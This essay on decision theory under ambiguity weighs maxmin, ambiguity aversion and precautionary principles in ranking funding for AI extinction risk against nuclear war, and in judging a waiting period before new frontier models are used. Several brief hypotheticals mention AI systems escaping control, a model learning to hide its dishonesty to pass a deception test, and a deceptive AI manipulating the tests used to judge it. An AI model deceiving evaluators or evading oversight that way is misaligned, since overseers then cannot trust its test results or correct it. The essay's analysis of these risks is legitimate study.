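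They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to defend their numbers. That rule is fair in a debate about restrictions, but a funder comparing two risks has no reason to look for errors in only one direction or for only one risk. The scoring rule gives forecasters the same incentive to overstate the chance of nuclear extinction.

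In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that giving probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. But skill at predicting AI progress is weak evidence about whether someone who gave extinction a 1% chance should have given it 0.01%.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, contrasts AI risk with nuclear war. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Either it was on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because a 10% chance of war in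 the next decade would mostly reflect how events might unfold, which more research can't determine.

This distinction makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser who has to choose now, because only the average probability counts. It matters more to someone who can wait for the research. The distinction also fits nuclear *war* better than nuclear extinction, because whether smoke from burning cities could starve everyone depends on facts about climate and farming that are already fixed but unknown.

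### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more general case in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized, among others, people who thought that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones because any imaginable chance of success would justify them. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is probably better, because three perfect reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is far above average.

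Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Suppose someone expects a quantity to be around $m$, with a standard deviation of $s$, and then receives an estimate $X$ whose error has a standard deviation of $e$. If both follow bell curves, the revised guess is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(X-m)$$

In Karnofsky's example, $m$ is 0, $s$ is 1 and $X$ is 10. The revised guess is 5 if the estimate's error is also 1, but only 0.1 if the error is 10. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses this adjustment as a proposed answer to the optimizer's curse. The curse is that the option with the highest rough estimate tends to be overestimated.

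The formula can be applied to AI and nuclear risk using orders of magnitude. Suppose that, before hearing any specific argument, someone guesses that a typical danger has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction this century, give or take a factor of ten. They then receive estimates of 10% for AI and 1% for nuclear war.

| Estimate received | Typical error | Middle value after adjusting | Average after adjusting |
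|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 10% | Factor of 10 | 0.32% | 1.2% |
| AI, 10% | Factor of 100 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Nuclear war, 1% | Factor of 3 | 0.43% | 0.7% |

With a typical error of a factor of 10, the middle value for AI falls below that for nuclear war. The average for AI stays above it, because AI risk might be many times higher than its middle value. Expected utility depends on the average, so this person should still fund AI work. Nuclear work comes first only if the AI estimate is much rougher, as in the second row.

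The result also depends on the starting guess. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry starts from a published figure of $100 per life saved and estimates what a typical charity in that field achieves. His estimate is about $4,500 per life if most such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by only a factor of ten. One could in principle collect the data for charities, but nobody has a list of comparable threats to humanity from which to work out a typical risk of extinction.

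Karnofsky also uses the formula against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening an unimaginably large harm. If the likely error is as large as the claim, bigger claims get smaller adjusted values. This may be a good reason to distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future lives. But it can't justify ranking nuclear work above AI work, since the same future lives are at stake in both.

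### A lower probability or a smaller weight

These arguments mix two claims. The first is a belief that the true probability of an AI catastrophe is probably lower than the published figures. The second is an attitude toward uncertainty, that an unreliable estimate deserves less weight in a decision even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Karnofsky wanted donors to prefer well-grounded estimates to shaky ones, but his formula does this only by changing what they should believe, not by adding ambiguity aversion. Toby Ord made this point in a comment on the post, arguing that Karnofsky was objecting to uncorrected estimates rather than to maximising expected value. Ord agreed that donors should correct their estimates, but he thought bell curves were the wrong model for cases like Pascal's mugging. The selection effects and scoring incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are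 also reasons to believe a lower estimate.

If such reasons bring someone's average estimate for AI risk below their average for nuclear war, expected utility ranks nuclear work first, even without ambiguity aversion. The same reasons have much less effect under maxmin, where a sceptic can put nuclear work first only if they are confident that AI risk is below about 2%, the upper end of the range for nuclear war. That confidence is hard to combine with the view that nobody has any basis for estimating AI risk.

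Suppose a funder has corrected for every bias and estimates both risks at 1%, but is much less certain of the AI figure. Discounting AI risk further because of that uncertainty would reflect the funder's attitude to uncertainty. Ambiguity aversion supports the further discount if the funder cares about the difference their own money makes, or doubts that the work will reduce the risk. Otherwise, it supports giving AI risk higher priority.

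In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to difference-making ambiguity aversion for governments. They want policymakers to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions proved wrong. A maxmin chooser who compares each policy with doing nothing would apply much the same test. Early warning systems and whistleblower protections pass it easily.

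Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice doesn't clearly pass this test. They recommend that governments cautiously promote competition and open models, but concede that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. If AI risk is 50%, even a small proportional increase would do great harm. In a comment on the 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander raised a related doubt, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably.

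### Gardiner's conditions for precaution

Official versions of the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry", differ in strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement goes further, calling for precautions even before scientists have established cause and effect, and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the dangerous activity.

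In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle. In his example, one option brings you either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option seems wise. Gardiner's "core" principle recommends the option with the least bad worst outcome when four conditions hold:

- nobody knows the probabilities, or what people know about them is extremely insecure;
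- the decision-makers care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- the threats are credible.

Gardiner applied this principle to climate change and genetically modified crops. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle captures our intuitions even about the standard environmental cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein extends the reasoning to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, mainly to test it. The journalist Derek Thompson comes closer to advocating it. He argues that AI has emergent dangers that even its developers don't foresee, and that these justify "extraordinary" regulation to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

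AI risk meets the condition that probabilities be unknown about as well as any danger could, and Narayanan and Kapoor make perhaps the best case for this. Nuclear war meets it less fully. Sunstein distinguishes complete ignorance of a probability from "bounded" uncertainty, where the probability lies within a known range. Both risks in the worked example are bounded, but the uncertainty about AI is much closer to complete ignorance.

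Credibility is harder to agree on. Nuclear weapons exist, and everyone understands how they could kill hundreds of millions of people, though an extinction risk as low as Grilo's estimate would be easy to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones, and that detecting deceptive systems is an engineering problem. It seems wrong to treat the risk as fantasy when the median AI researcher puts it at 5%, but the condition about unknown probabilities requires us to distrust those same forecasts. The underlying difficulty, as Sunstein points out, is that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already assigned it a probability.

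Extinction is unacceptable whatever causes it, so the remaining condition is that people would lose little by being cautious. Whether this holds depends on the precaution. People would lose little by setting up a crisis hotline but might lose a great deal by giving up nuclear deterrence. Safety research involves little sacrifice compared with a ban on advanced AI, which Sunstein thinks would sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under extreme uncertainty, assumes that the benefits will likely outweigh the risks. The encyclopedia attributes another reading to Aldred, under which the condition holds whenever an outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it. On that reading, avoiding extinction would justify almost any sacrifice.

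Like maximin, Gardiner's principle compares worst *outcomes*, so it can't tell a funder whether to choose AI or nuclear work.

### The case of a waiting period

Precaution can also fail to guide a decision when both acting and not acting are dangerous. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing", because regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks.

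Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research is a good test case. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay. If a year's delay removes a tenth of AI risk, as assumed earlier, a 126-day delay would remove about 3.5%.

The proposal resembles an example of Sven Ove Hansson's that the encyclopedia describes. A lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink there. Some scientists think the treatment would work, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die anyway. Maximin rules out the treatment, because the worst outcome would be a dead lake and sick animals. Minimax regret favors it, because failing to save the lake would be a worse mistake than treating it needlessly. If the lake is humanity and the treatment is the waiting period,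 maximin counts against waiting, because humanity might die out anyway after enjoying fewer of AI's potential benefits. A precautionary defense of waiting therefore needs at least a range of probabilities.

Consider the lost benefits. Let $b$ be the share of each year's value that comes from advanced AI once it exists, and $H$ the number of future years that count. A delay of $t$ years costs a fraction $tb/H$ of the future's value if humanity survives, and removes $0.1ta$ of AI risk. For short delays, $t$ cancels, and waiting is worthwhile if

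$$0.1a > (1-a)\,\frac{b}{H}$$

Suppose AI would provide half of each year's value.

| Years that count | AI risk above which waiting is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |

If only the next century counts, the worked example's range for AI risk spans the threshold. At a 50% risk, the gain from waiting is 20 times the loss, but at 0.1% the loss is about 50 times the gain. World-level maxmin therefore favours waiting, while difference-making maxmin opposes it. If the next million years count, waiting does more good than harm across the whole range.

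A rival's lead is a different kind of worst case. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but still opposes slowing down, arguing that the West must not hold back its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. Suppose a rival's victory would make the future 20% less valuable. If AI risk is 50%, a 126-day delay is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of that victory by more than about 17 percentage points. If AI risk is 5%, the limit is only 0.9 points. A four-month delay could plausibly raise the chance by more than 0.9 points, but probably not by more than 17.

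The usual reply to the charge of paralysis is that both courses have worst cases, but one is much worse. Rendall (2017), in an early draft of *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, adds that the reasons for fear must also be unequal. Almost any action could cause a disaster by some unlikely route, but usually we have no more reason to fear acting than refraining. He thinks only a few dangers, such as thermonuclear war and runaway climate change, have a well-understood mechanism that makes one course clearly riskier. Sunstein accepts much of this. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defended precautions against truly catastrophic outcomes. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions, including that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

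The reply fails if the rival's lead could itself cause extinction. If careful companies wait while less careful ones don't, AI risk could rise by more than the 3.5% that waiting removes. Waiting would then increase the danger however high AI risk is, and would increase it most at the highest estimates. An advocate of waiting has to argue that competitors would comply or would stay behind, which no estimate of AI risk can show. Critics of the industry also doubt that there is a race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of comparing AI to nuclear weapons while using a supposed arms race as a pretext to discard safety thresholds from the nuclear era.

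In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, falls on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A waiting period clearly restricts companies before anyone has shown harm. But it falls on the developers whose systems might escape control, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan mainly worry about restricting toolmakers because of what criminals might do. Whether it bypasses normal procedures depends on whether companies adopt it voluntarily, a legislature passes it or a president orders it.

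They also doubt that governments could hold AI back for long. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, but inspectors could at least track enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines a world in which making a small nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Similarly, restrictions on a fixed level of AI capability would become more intrusive as that capability became cheaper. This objection is much stronger against permanent limits than against a 60-day wait. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think testing models before release could usefully give defenders more time to prepare.

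### Funding work and restricting a technology

Ranking the risks means comparing $a$ with $n$, but deciding whether to slow AI means comparing $a$ with the loss from delay. A funder can therefore rank AI above nuclear war without supporting a slowdown, or rank it lower and still support one. If AI risk is 3% and nuclear risk is 1%, AI work is the better use of the budget, but slowing AI isn't worthwhile for someone who counts only the next century. If AI risk is instead 0.5%, the budget is better spent on nuclear work, but slowing AI is easily worthwhile for someone who counts a million years.

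Attitudes to risk can also affect the second decision even when there is no ambiguity. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes an alternative to the precautionary principle that still takes the downsides of precautions into account. A cautious person gives the better outcomes less weight than their probability, for example $p^2$ instead of $p$. With that weighting, the threshold for waiting in the 100-year case falls from 4.8% to about 2.4%. Caution alone could then lead someone who knew that AI risk was exactly 3% to favour waiting. Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion.

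Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to restrictions is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This isn't ambiguity aversion either, because it would apply even to an official who was sure that AI risk was 10% but couldn't justify the figure to everyone else. The objection doesn't apply to a foundation choosing between grants, and they say that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they also call for more public funding of research on AI risks, including collaborations between people with opposing views.

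Governments can also fund prevention using less exact numbers. Shulman and Thornley use published estimates to argue that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within a decade. They admit that the AI estimates are the most speculative, but argue that spending on prevention often passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if the risks exceed some low value. A government could therefore fund both AI and nuclear work without settling which risk is larger.

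Much of the dispute over restrictions is about who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement puts it on the people who want to build a dangerous technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to stop them. This matters to anyone who applies maxmin to the difference a policy makes, because their conclusion can depend on which option they treat as the default, and ambiguity aversion doesn't determine that choice. If only the next century counts and the default is to carry on, waiting looks worse because AI risk might be 0.1%. If the default is instead to wait, carrying on looks worse because the risk might be 50%.

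## Whether people are ambiguity averse and whether they should be

An ambiguity-averse funder and a neutral one can rank AI risk and nuclear war differently, so it matters how common the aversion is and whether it is reasonable. Many people prefer known odds in some situations but often prefer unknown odds in others. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether people should keep such preferences once they understand the consequences.

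### Gains, losses and long odds

Ellsberg's bets offered a prize at roughly even odds. Attitudes to ambiguity change when people stand to lose money or when the odds are long, a fourfold pattern that the economists Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen described in their 2015 survey of the experiments. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) found the same pattern in two experiments on stock indices, reported in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*.

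| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity seeking |
| Loss | Ambiguity seeking | Ambiguity averse |

The majorities are often small. When researchers offered Americans a prize for drawing any of nine out of ten colours, 58% made the ambiguity-averse choice. When only one colour won, 60% made the ambiguity-seeking choice.

By most estimates, human extinction is an unlikely loss, so people who care about the state of the world should dislike ambiguity about it. Donors who care about the difference they make face an unlikely gain, the small chance that their money saves the world, and people tend to like ambiguity about unlikely gains. In the earlier case where both risks had a midpoint of 1%, world-level aversion favoured AI work and difference-making aversion favoured nuclear work. A liking for ambiguity about the difference one makes would therefore favour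 AI work. If the fourfold pattern carries over to catastrophes, both kinds of donor should lean towards AI.

That assumption is very uncertain, partly because the pattern may not reflect a like or dislike of ambiguity. In July 2022, researchers surveyed Osaka residents online about bets on a box of 100 balls in ten colours and bets on the heaviest hour of rain in the city that August. They worked out which known probability each person treated as equivalent to each ambiguous one. When the bets could lose money, an extra ten percentage points of likelihood raised that equivalent by an average of only about 2.7 points for the box and about half a point for rain.

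People who answer like this treat unfamiliar probabilities as though they were near the middle. They overestimate the chances of unlikely events and underestimate the chances of likely ones, which is enough to produce the results in all four cells of the table.

The survey also asked whether people had prepared for floods by storing water, packing an emergency bag, checking evacuation routes or buying insurance, which makes it unusual in looking at how people prevent real losses. Ambiguity aversion did not predict any difference in preparation. Insensitivity to likelihood predicted less preparation in only one of the four groups, which considered winning bets on rain, and only among people in that group who scored well on a short reasoning test. The more insensitive people may have prepared less because they saw little difference between a high chance of damage and a lower one. With so many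 comparisons, though, this result could be a fluke.

### What insurers charge

Insurers deal with unlikely losses professionally. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), actuaries advised an imaginary computer manufacturer on prices when the probability of a loss was either clear or ambiguous. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) concluded from surveys of prices that actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers were all ambiguity averse.

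Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether the source of ambiguity affects insurers' prices. Eighty American insurance professionals each priced three imaginary policies, one for flood, one for hurricane and one for fire. A severe event would cost the insurer $100,000 per house, and two modelling firms had estimated its annual probability. The firms either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one confident of 0.5% and the other of 2%. The table shows the lowest annual premium that participants would accept, before administrative costs.

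| What the two firms estimate | Geometric mean premium | Median premium |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 |

The mean premium was 25% higher for the agreed range than for the known risk, and 30% higher for the conflict. But ambiguity aversion may not explain all of this. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, whereas the ordinary average is 1.25%. An insurer who averaged the two figures would expect to pay out $1,250 rather than $1,000. Adding the same 28% margin as for the known risk gives $1,601, almost exactly what participants charged for the range. The paper includes a check for this averaging, but it uses $1,125 instead of $1,250.

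The medians are better evidence of aversion. The median premium for the known risk was exactly the expected loss, while the median premiums for the range and for the conflicting estimates were $250 and $675 above the ordinary average. When the firms disagreed, the typical participant charged nearly as much as if the higher estimate were right.

Conflicting experts are a rough model of AI forecasting, and experts who agree on a range are a very rough model of nuclear forecasting, since nuclear experts disagree too. Overall, participants charged 4.5% more when experts conflicted than when they agreed on a range, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes, but neither difference was statistically significant. For fires, they charged 8.3% *less*, and that difference was statistically significant.

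Insurers also interpreted disagreement differently depending on the hazard. For fires, all of those who saw both firms estimate 1% thought both were competent, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they expect experts to agree. For hurricanes, 52% thought something was unusual when both firms estimated 1%, compared with 46% when the firms disagreed and 32% when they gave a range. AI resembles hurricanes in this respect, because a group of forecasters who all put the risk of extinction at exactly 1% would look suspicious.

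In the experiments in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people treated conflicting and ambiguous lotteries alike when they compared either one with a smaller but certain reward. But when they had to choose between two lotteries that were otherwise identical, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one in favor of the ambiguous one. A funder who compares AI and nuclear war side by side may therefore react more strongly to the disagreement about AI than one who considers each risk separately.

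Insurers charge premiums to take on risks they could refuse, whereas humanity already faces both AI and nuclear risk. A better comparison is an insurer that already holds both kinds of policy and can pay to get rid of one. If it values the policies as it prices them, it would pay up to $1,596 to shed the policy with the ambiguous range and up to $1,281 to shed the one with the known risk. The premiums therefore fit better with giving priority to AI than to the better-understood risk of nuclear war, although nobody in these studies faced that choice.

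Insurers also have commercial reasons to charge more for ambiguous risks. *Ambiguity and Insurance* models a firm that maximises profit but must keep its probability of ruin low enough, given the range of estimates. The firm may need to hold more capital for more ambiguous policies, which raises their price. Kunreuther and colleagues found that worries about insolvency influenced premiums. A foundation doesn't have to pay out if a catastrophe happens, so these reasons don't apply to its choice of grants.

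### Changing plans and sunk costs

Ambiguity aversion may be a mistake even if it is common. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that it leads people to choices that most economists would consider irrational. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after somebody explains what it involves, without adding new information.

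A 2008 draft of *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* gives an example. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. A gambler who uses the maxmin rule can first buy a ticket that pays $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. He then learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, he gets a free $10 bet on either black or red.

Suppose the ticket costs $3. The gambler's best plan is to buy it and bet on red, because he then wins $10 if the ball is red or yellow, which has a known probability of two thirds. This plan is worth $3.67 after the price of the ticket is subtracted. If the ticket costs more than $3.33, his best plan is to skip it and bet on black, which is worth $3.33.

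Now suppose the ball is not yellow. To stick to his plan, the gambler must bet on red if he bought the ticket and on black if he didn't, even though he faces the same bets either way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that money he has already spent is affecting a decision it has no bearing on.

If he instead reconsiders, he switches to black once yellow is ruled out, because the chance of red could then be anything from zero to two thirds. He has then paid $3 to win on black or yellow, which was worth only $0.33 by the standard he used at the start, so he would have done better not to buy the ticket.

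"Sunk cost" is a slightly unfair name for the first problem, because the gambler bets on red because that bet completed a hedge with his yellow ticket, not because he wants his $3 back. But the ticket is worthless once he knows the ball isn't yellow, so it is hard to see why it should affect his next bet.

### A free test of AI risk

A maxmin chooser may also refuse free information. Suppose a funder knows that nuclear risk is 2%. AI risk is 3% if advanced systems turn out to be hard to control and 0% if they don't, and the funder is sure that the two cases are equally likely. AI risk is therefore 1.5%, with no ambiguity. If the budget can remove a tenth of either risk, nuclear work reduces risk by 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.015) = 0.0005 more than AI work.

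Somebody then offers a free test of whether a current model deceives its users. The model is equally likely to pass or fail, but experts disagree about whether a pass would mean that honest systems are easy to build or that the model has learned to hide its dishonesty. Let $q$ be the probability that control is hard if the model passes, and suppose the funder allows every $q$ from 10% to 90%. Since the overall probability that control is hard is one half, the probability that it is hard after a fail is $1-q$, which has the same range. So after either result, AI risk could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7%.

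| When the funder decides | Lowest value of AI work | Lowest value of nuclear work | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test | 0.9668 | 0.9673 | Nuclear |
| After a pass | 0.9562 | 0.9555 | AI |
| After a fail | 0.9562 | 0.9555 | AI |

The funder will switch to AI work whatever the test result. Evaluated before the test, switching is 0.0005 worse than always funding nuclear work under every admissible $q$. A funder who foresees the switch will decline the test, and would give up to a quarter of the benefit of nuclear work to avoid seeing the result.

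An expected utility maximiser has a single value for $q$ and can't lose from a free test. If $q$ is 50%, the result changes nothing. If it is 90%, they fund AI work after a pass and nuclear work after a fail, and gain 0.00035 on average.

The problem comes from dilation, in which updating every prior on the result widens the range of probabilities instead of narrowing it. Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, tested whether dilation affects real choices by asking people to value bets on ambiguous urns before and after they saw a ball drawn. The theory implies that ambiguity-averse people value the bets less after the draw, but the results contradicted this. Real people may be less prone to this problem than the maxmin rule implies.

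Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject proposed ways to repair the rule. Hanany and Klibanoff would let the funder discard any priors that would make them abandon their original plan. Here, the funder would discard every $q$ above two thirds after a pass, and every $q$ below one third after a fail. The funder's beliefs about the test would then depend on what they wanted to do. Epstein and Schneider would require a credal set that never leads to such reversals. The funder would then have to treat an AI risk of 2.7% as possible from the start, despite being sure that it was 1.5%, and would fund AI work with or without the test.

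Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people in Ellsberg's experiments misapply a sensible habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet often knows more about the odds than you do or can influence them, so it is wise to be wary. Nobody sets the contents of an urn or the size of a catastrophic risk to make someone lose a bet. But grant applicants do know more about their projects than funders do, which is a good reason to be cautious about projects whose effects are unclear. A deceptive AI system could also manipulate the tests people use to judge it. In those cases, funders should be cautious even if they don't dislike ambiguity in general.

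### Defences based on the value of chances

The argument from changing plans depends on how people choose over time. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish three kinds of chooser. A *myopic* funder would take the free test and switch to AI work. A *sophisticated* funder would foresee the switch and decline the test. A *resolute* funder would take the test and still fund nuclear work, as planned. The resolute funder loses nothing, but has to ignore what the maxmin rule recommends once the result is in.

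Bradley and Stefánsson note that most decision theorists think rational people are sophisticated. They defend ambiguity aversion by rejecting two assumptions behind the argument against it. One is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The other is that a plan is worth the same as a single act that leads to the same outcomes.

A case from the economist Peter Diamond shows why someone might reject both. Robbie and Bobbie have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, and tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to Robbie. If Robbie wins the toss, giving it to him is fair because Bobbie has had his chance. The same act would have been unfair without the toss, so the past matters to whether it is fair.

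*What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) argues that attitudes to risk are desires about how chances are distributed. People can value a chance of something for itself, and not in proportion to its size. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances* (Bradley, 2016) uses this idea to explain Ellsberg's results. If each increase in the chance of winning is worth less than the one before, a known 50% chance is better than one that might be 30% or 70%. A person can have this preference while holding a single set of beliefs about what the chances are.

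Applied to extinction, this gives the same formula as the smooth ambiguity rule, with the concave function measuring how much a given chance of survival is worth. But Bradley and Stefánsson mean *objective* chances, not degrees of belief, and it isn't clear that either an AI catastrophe or Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid has an objective chance.

The distinction could make a large difference. Suppose nuclear war has an objective 1% chance of causing extinction. Suppose also that AI will certainly cause extinction if control is hard and certainly won't if it is easy, and that the funder thinks there is a 1% probability that it is hard. Nuclear work would cut the nuclear risk by a tenth, and AI work would give humanity a 10% chance of surviving if control is hard. Expected utility ranks the two equally. If a chance of survival is instead valued at its square root, AI work is about six times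 as valuable, because it raises the chance of survival from 0 to 10% in the hard case, while nuclear work raises it only from 99% to 99.1%.

Other curves would give other ratios, and it is debatable whether a chance of survival has any value apart from survival. Bobbie can at least say he was treated fairly, but if humanity dies out, nobody is left to take comfort from having had a chance. The defence shows that some ambiguity-averse preferences can be coherent, but the reasons for valuing chances this way seem weaker for extinction than for sharing things between people.

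### Choosing for other people

Funders also decide on behalf of people who may not share their attitude to ambiguity. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve, 2018) opens with a government in this position. When a new strain of swine flu spread in 2009, nobody knew whether it would kill many people or almost none. The British government could spend £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, on preparations that included enough antivirals and vaccine for everyone, or it could spend far less on a limited supply.

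Rowe and Voorhoeve think it is permissible to give up something to avoid such uncertainty. They combine this caution with a concern for equality, both in people's prospects and in how their lives turn out. Voorhoeve takes a similar approach to climate policy in *Policy Evaluation under Severe Uncertainty*. *Moral burden of ambiguity aversion* (2020) presents a thought experiment about health care meant to show that Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory can recommend choices that are neither moral nor rational.

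Their concern for equality doesn't help much in choosing between two causes of extinction, because either would kill everyone. It would give some extra weight to preventing a nuclear war that killed some people and spared others.

If caution is permissible but not required, two officials with the same evidence can reasonably disagree. In the earlier case with equal midpoints, the AI option's lead at the world level was $0.0005(2\alpha-1)$, where α is the weight on the worst case. Replacing a director whose α is 0.6 with one whose α is 0.4 would therefore move the whole budget from AI to nuclear work. That seems arbitrary to the people whose lives are at stake, which is a good reason not to let funders follow their own temperament.

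Using the beneficiaries' attitudes seems more respectful. Because the lead is proportional to $2\alpha-1$, averaging it over the beneficiaries gives the same result as using their average α. The values from Dembo and colleagues' experiment would put AI work slightly ahead. But small bets in a laboratory are weak evidence of how people want others to protect them from extinction. Most of the possible beneficiaries haven't been born, so we can't ask them. And if ambiguity aversion is a misapplied habit, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein believe, deferring to it would be like deferring to people's mistakes in arithmetic.

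If a funder defers to its beneficiaries, their attitudes give it no reason to avoid ambiguity about the difference its own money makes, because they care whether they survive, not whose grant saved them. A foundation that favours nuclear work to avoid this ambiguity is following its own preferences or its donors'.

A neutral attitude to ambiguity is easier to justify to people who disagree about how cautious to be, since it favours neither the worst case nor the best. But a neutral funder still needs a single probability for AI risk, and one who picks 0.1% will fund different things from one who picks 50%. The case against ambiguity aversion doesn't supply that probability. In their 2009 *Rejoinder* to critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the Bayesian approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

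### What an expected utility maximiser can use

Expected utility maximisers can ignore α, and they don't have to choose between caring about how the world goes and caring about the difference they make. But they still need to know how much weight the high estimates deserve. Suppose the person described earlier, who put 4% weight on an AI risk of 50% and 96% on a risk of 0.1%, has an average nuclear risk estimate of 1.25%.

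The effectiveness of the work matters much more to this person than to a maxmin chooser. For this person, AI work has to remove about 5.9% of AI risk to match a 10% cut in nuclear risk, whereas about 0.2% was enough under maxmin.

They also have to check whether the work removes as large a share of the risk when the risk is high. Suppose AI work removes a tenth of the risk if the risk is 0.1%, but only a fiftieth if it is 50%, because the problem is so hard. Its expected benefit then falls from 0.0021 to 0.0005, which is less than the 0.0012 from nuclear work. Multiplying the average risk by the average effect, which is still 9.7%, would wrongly put the benefit of AI work at about 0.0020.

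Finally, wide disagreement about AI risk makes research into its size valuable. Consider the sceptic who gives the 50% estimate a 1% chance of being right and so funds nuclear work. If a perfect test could reveal which estimate is right, the sceptic would switch to AI work in the 1% of cases where the risk is high. The test would be worth

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.0125) \approx 0.0005$$

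or about two fifths of what nuclear work itself achieves. A world-level maxmin chooser would pay nothing for the same test, because they already fund AI work and judge the test by the case in which the risk is 50%.
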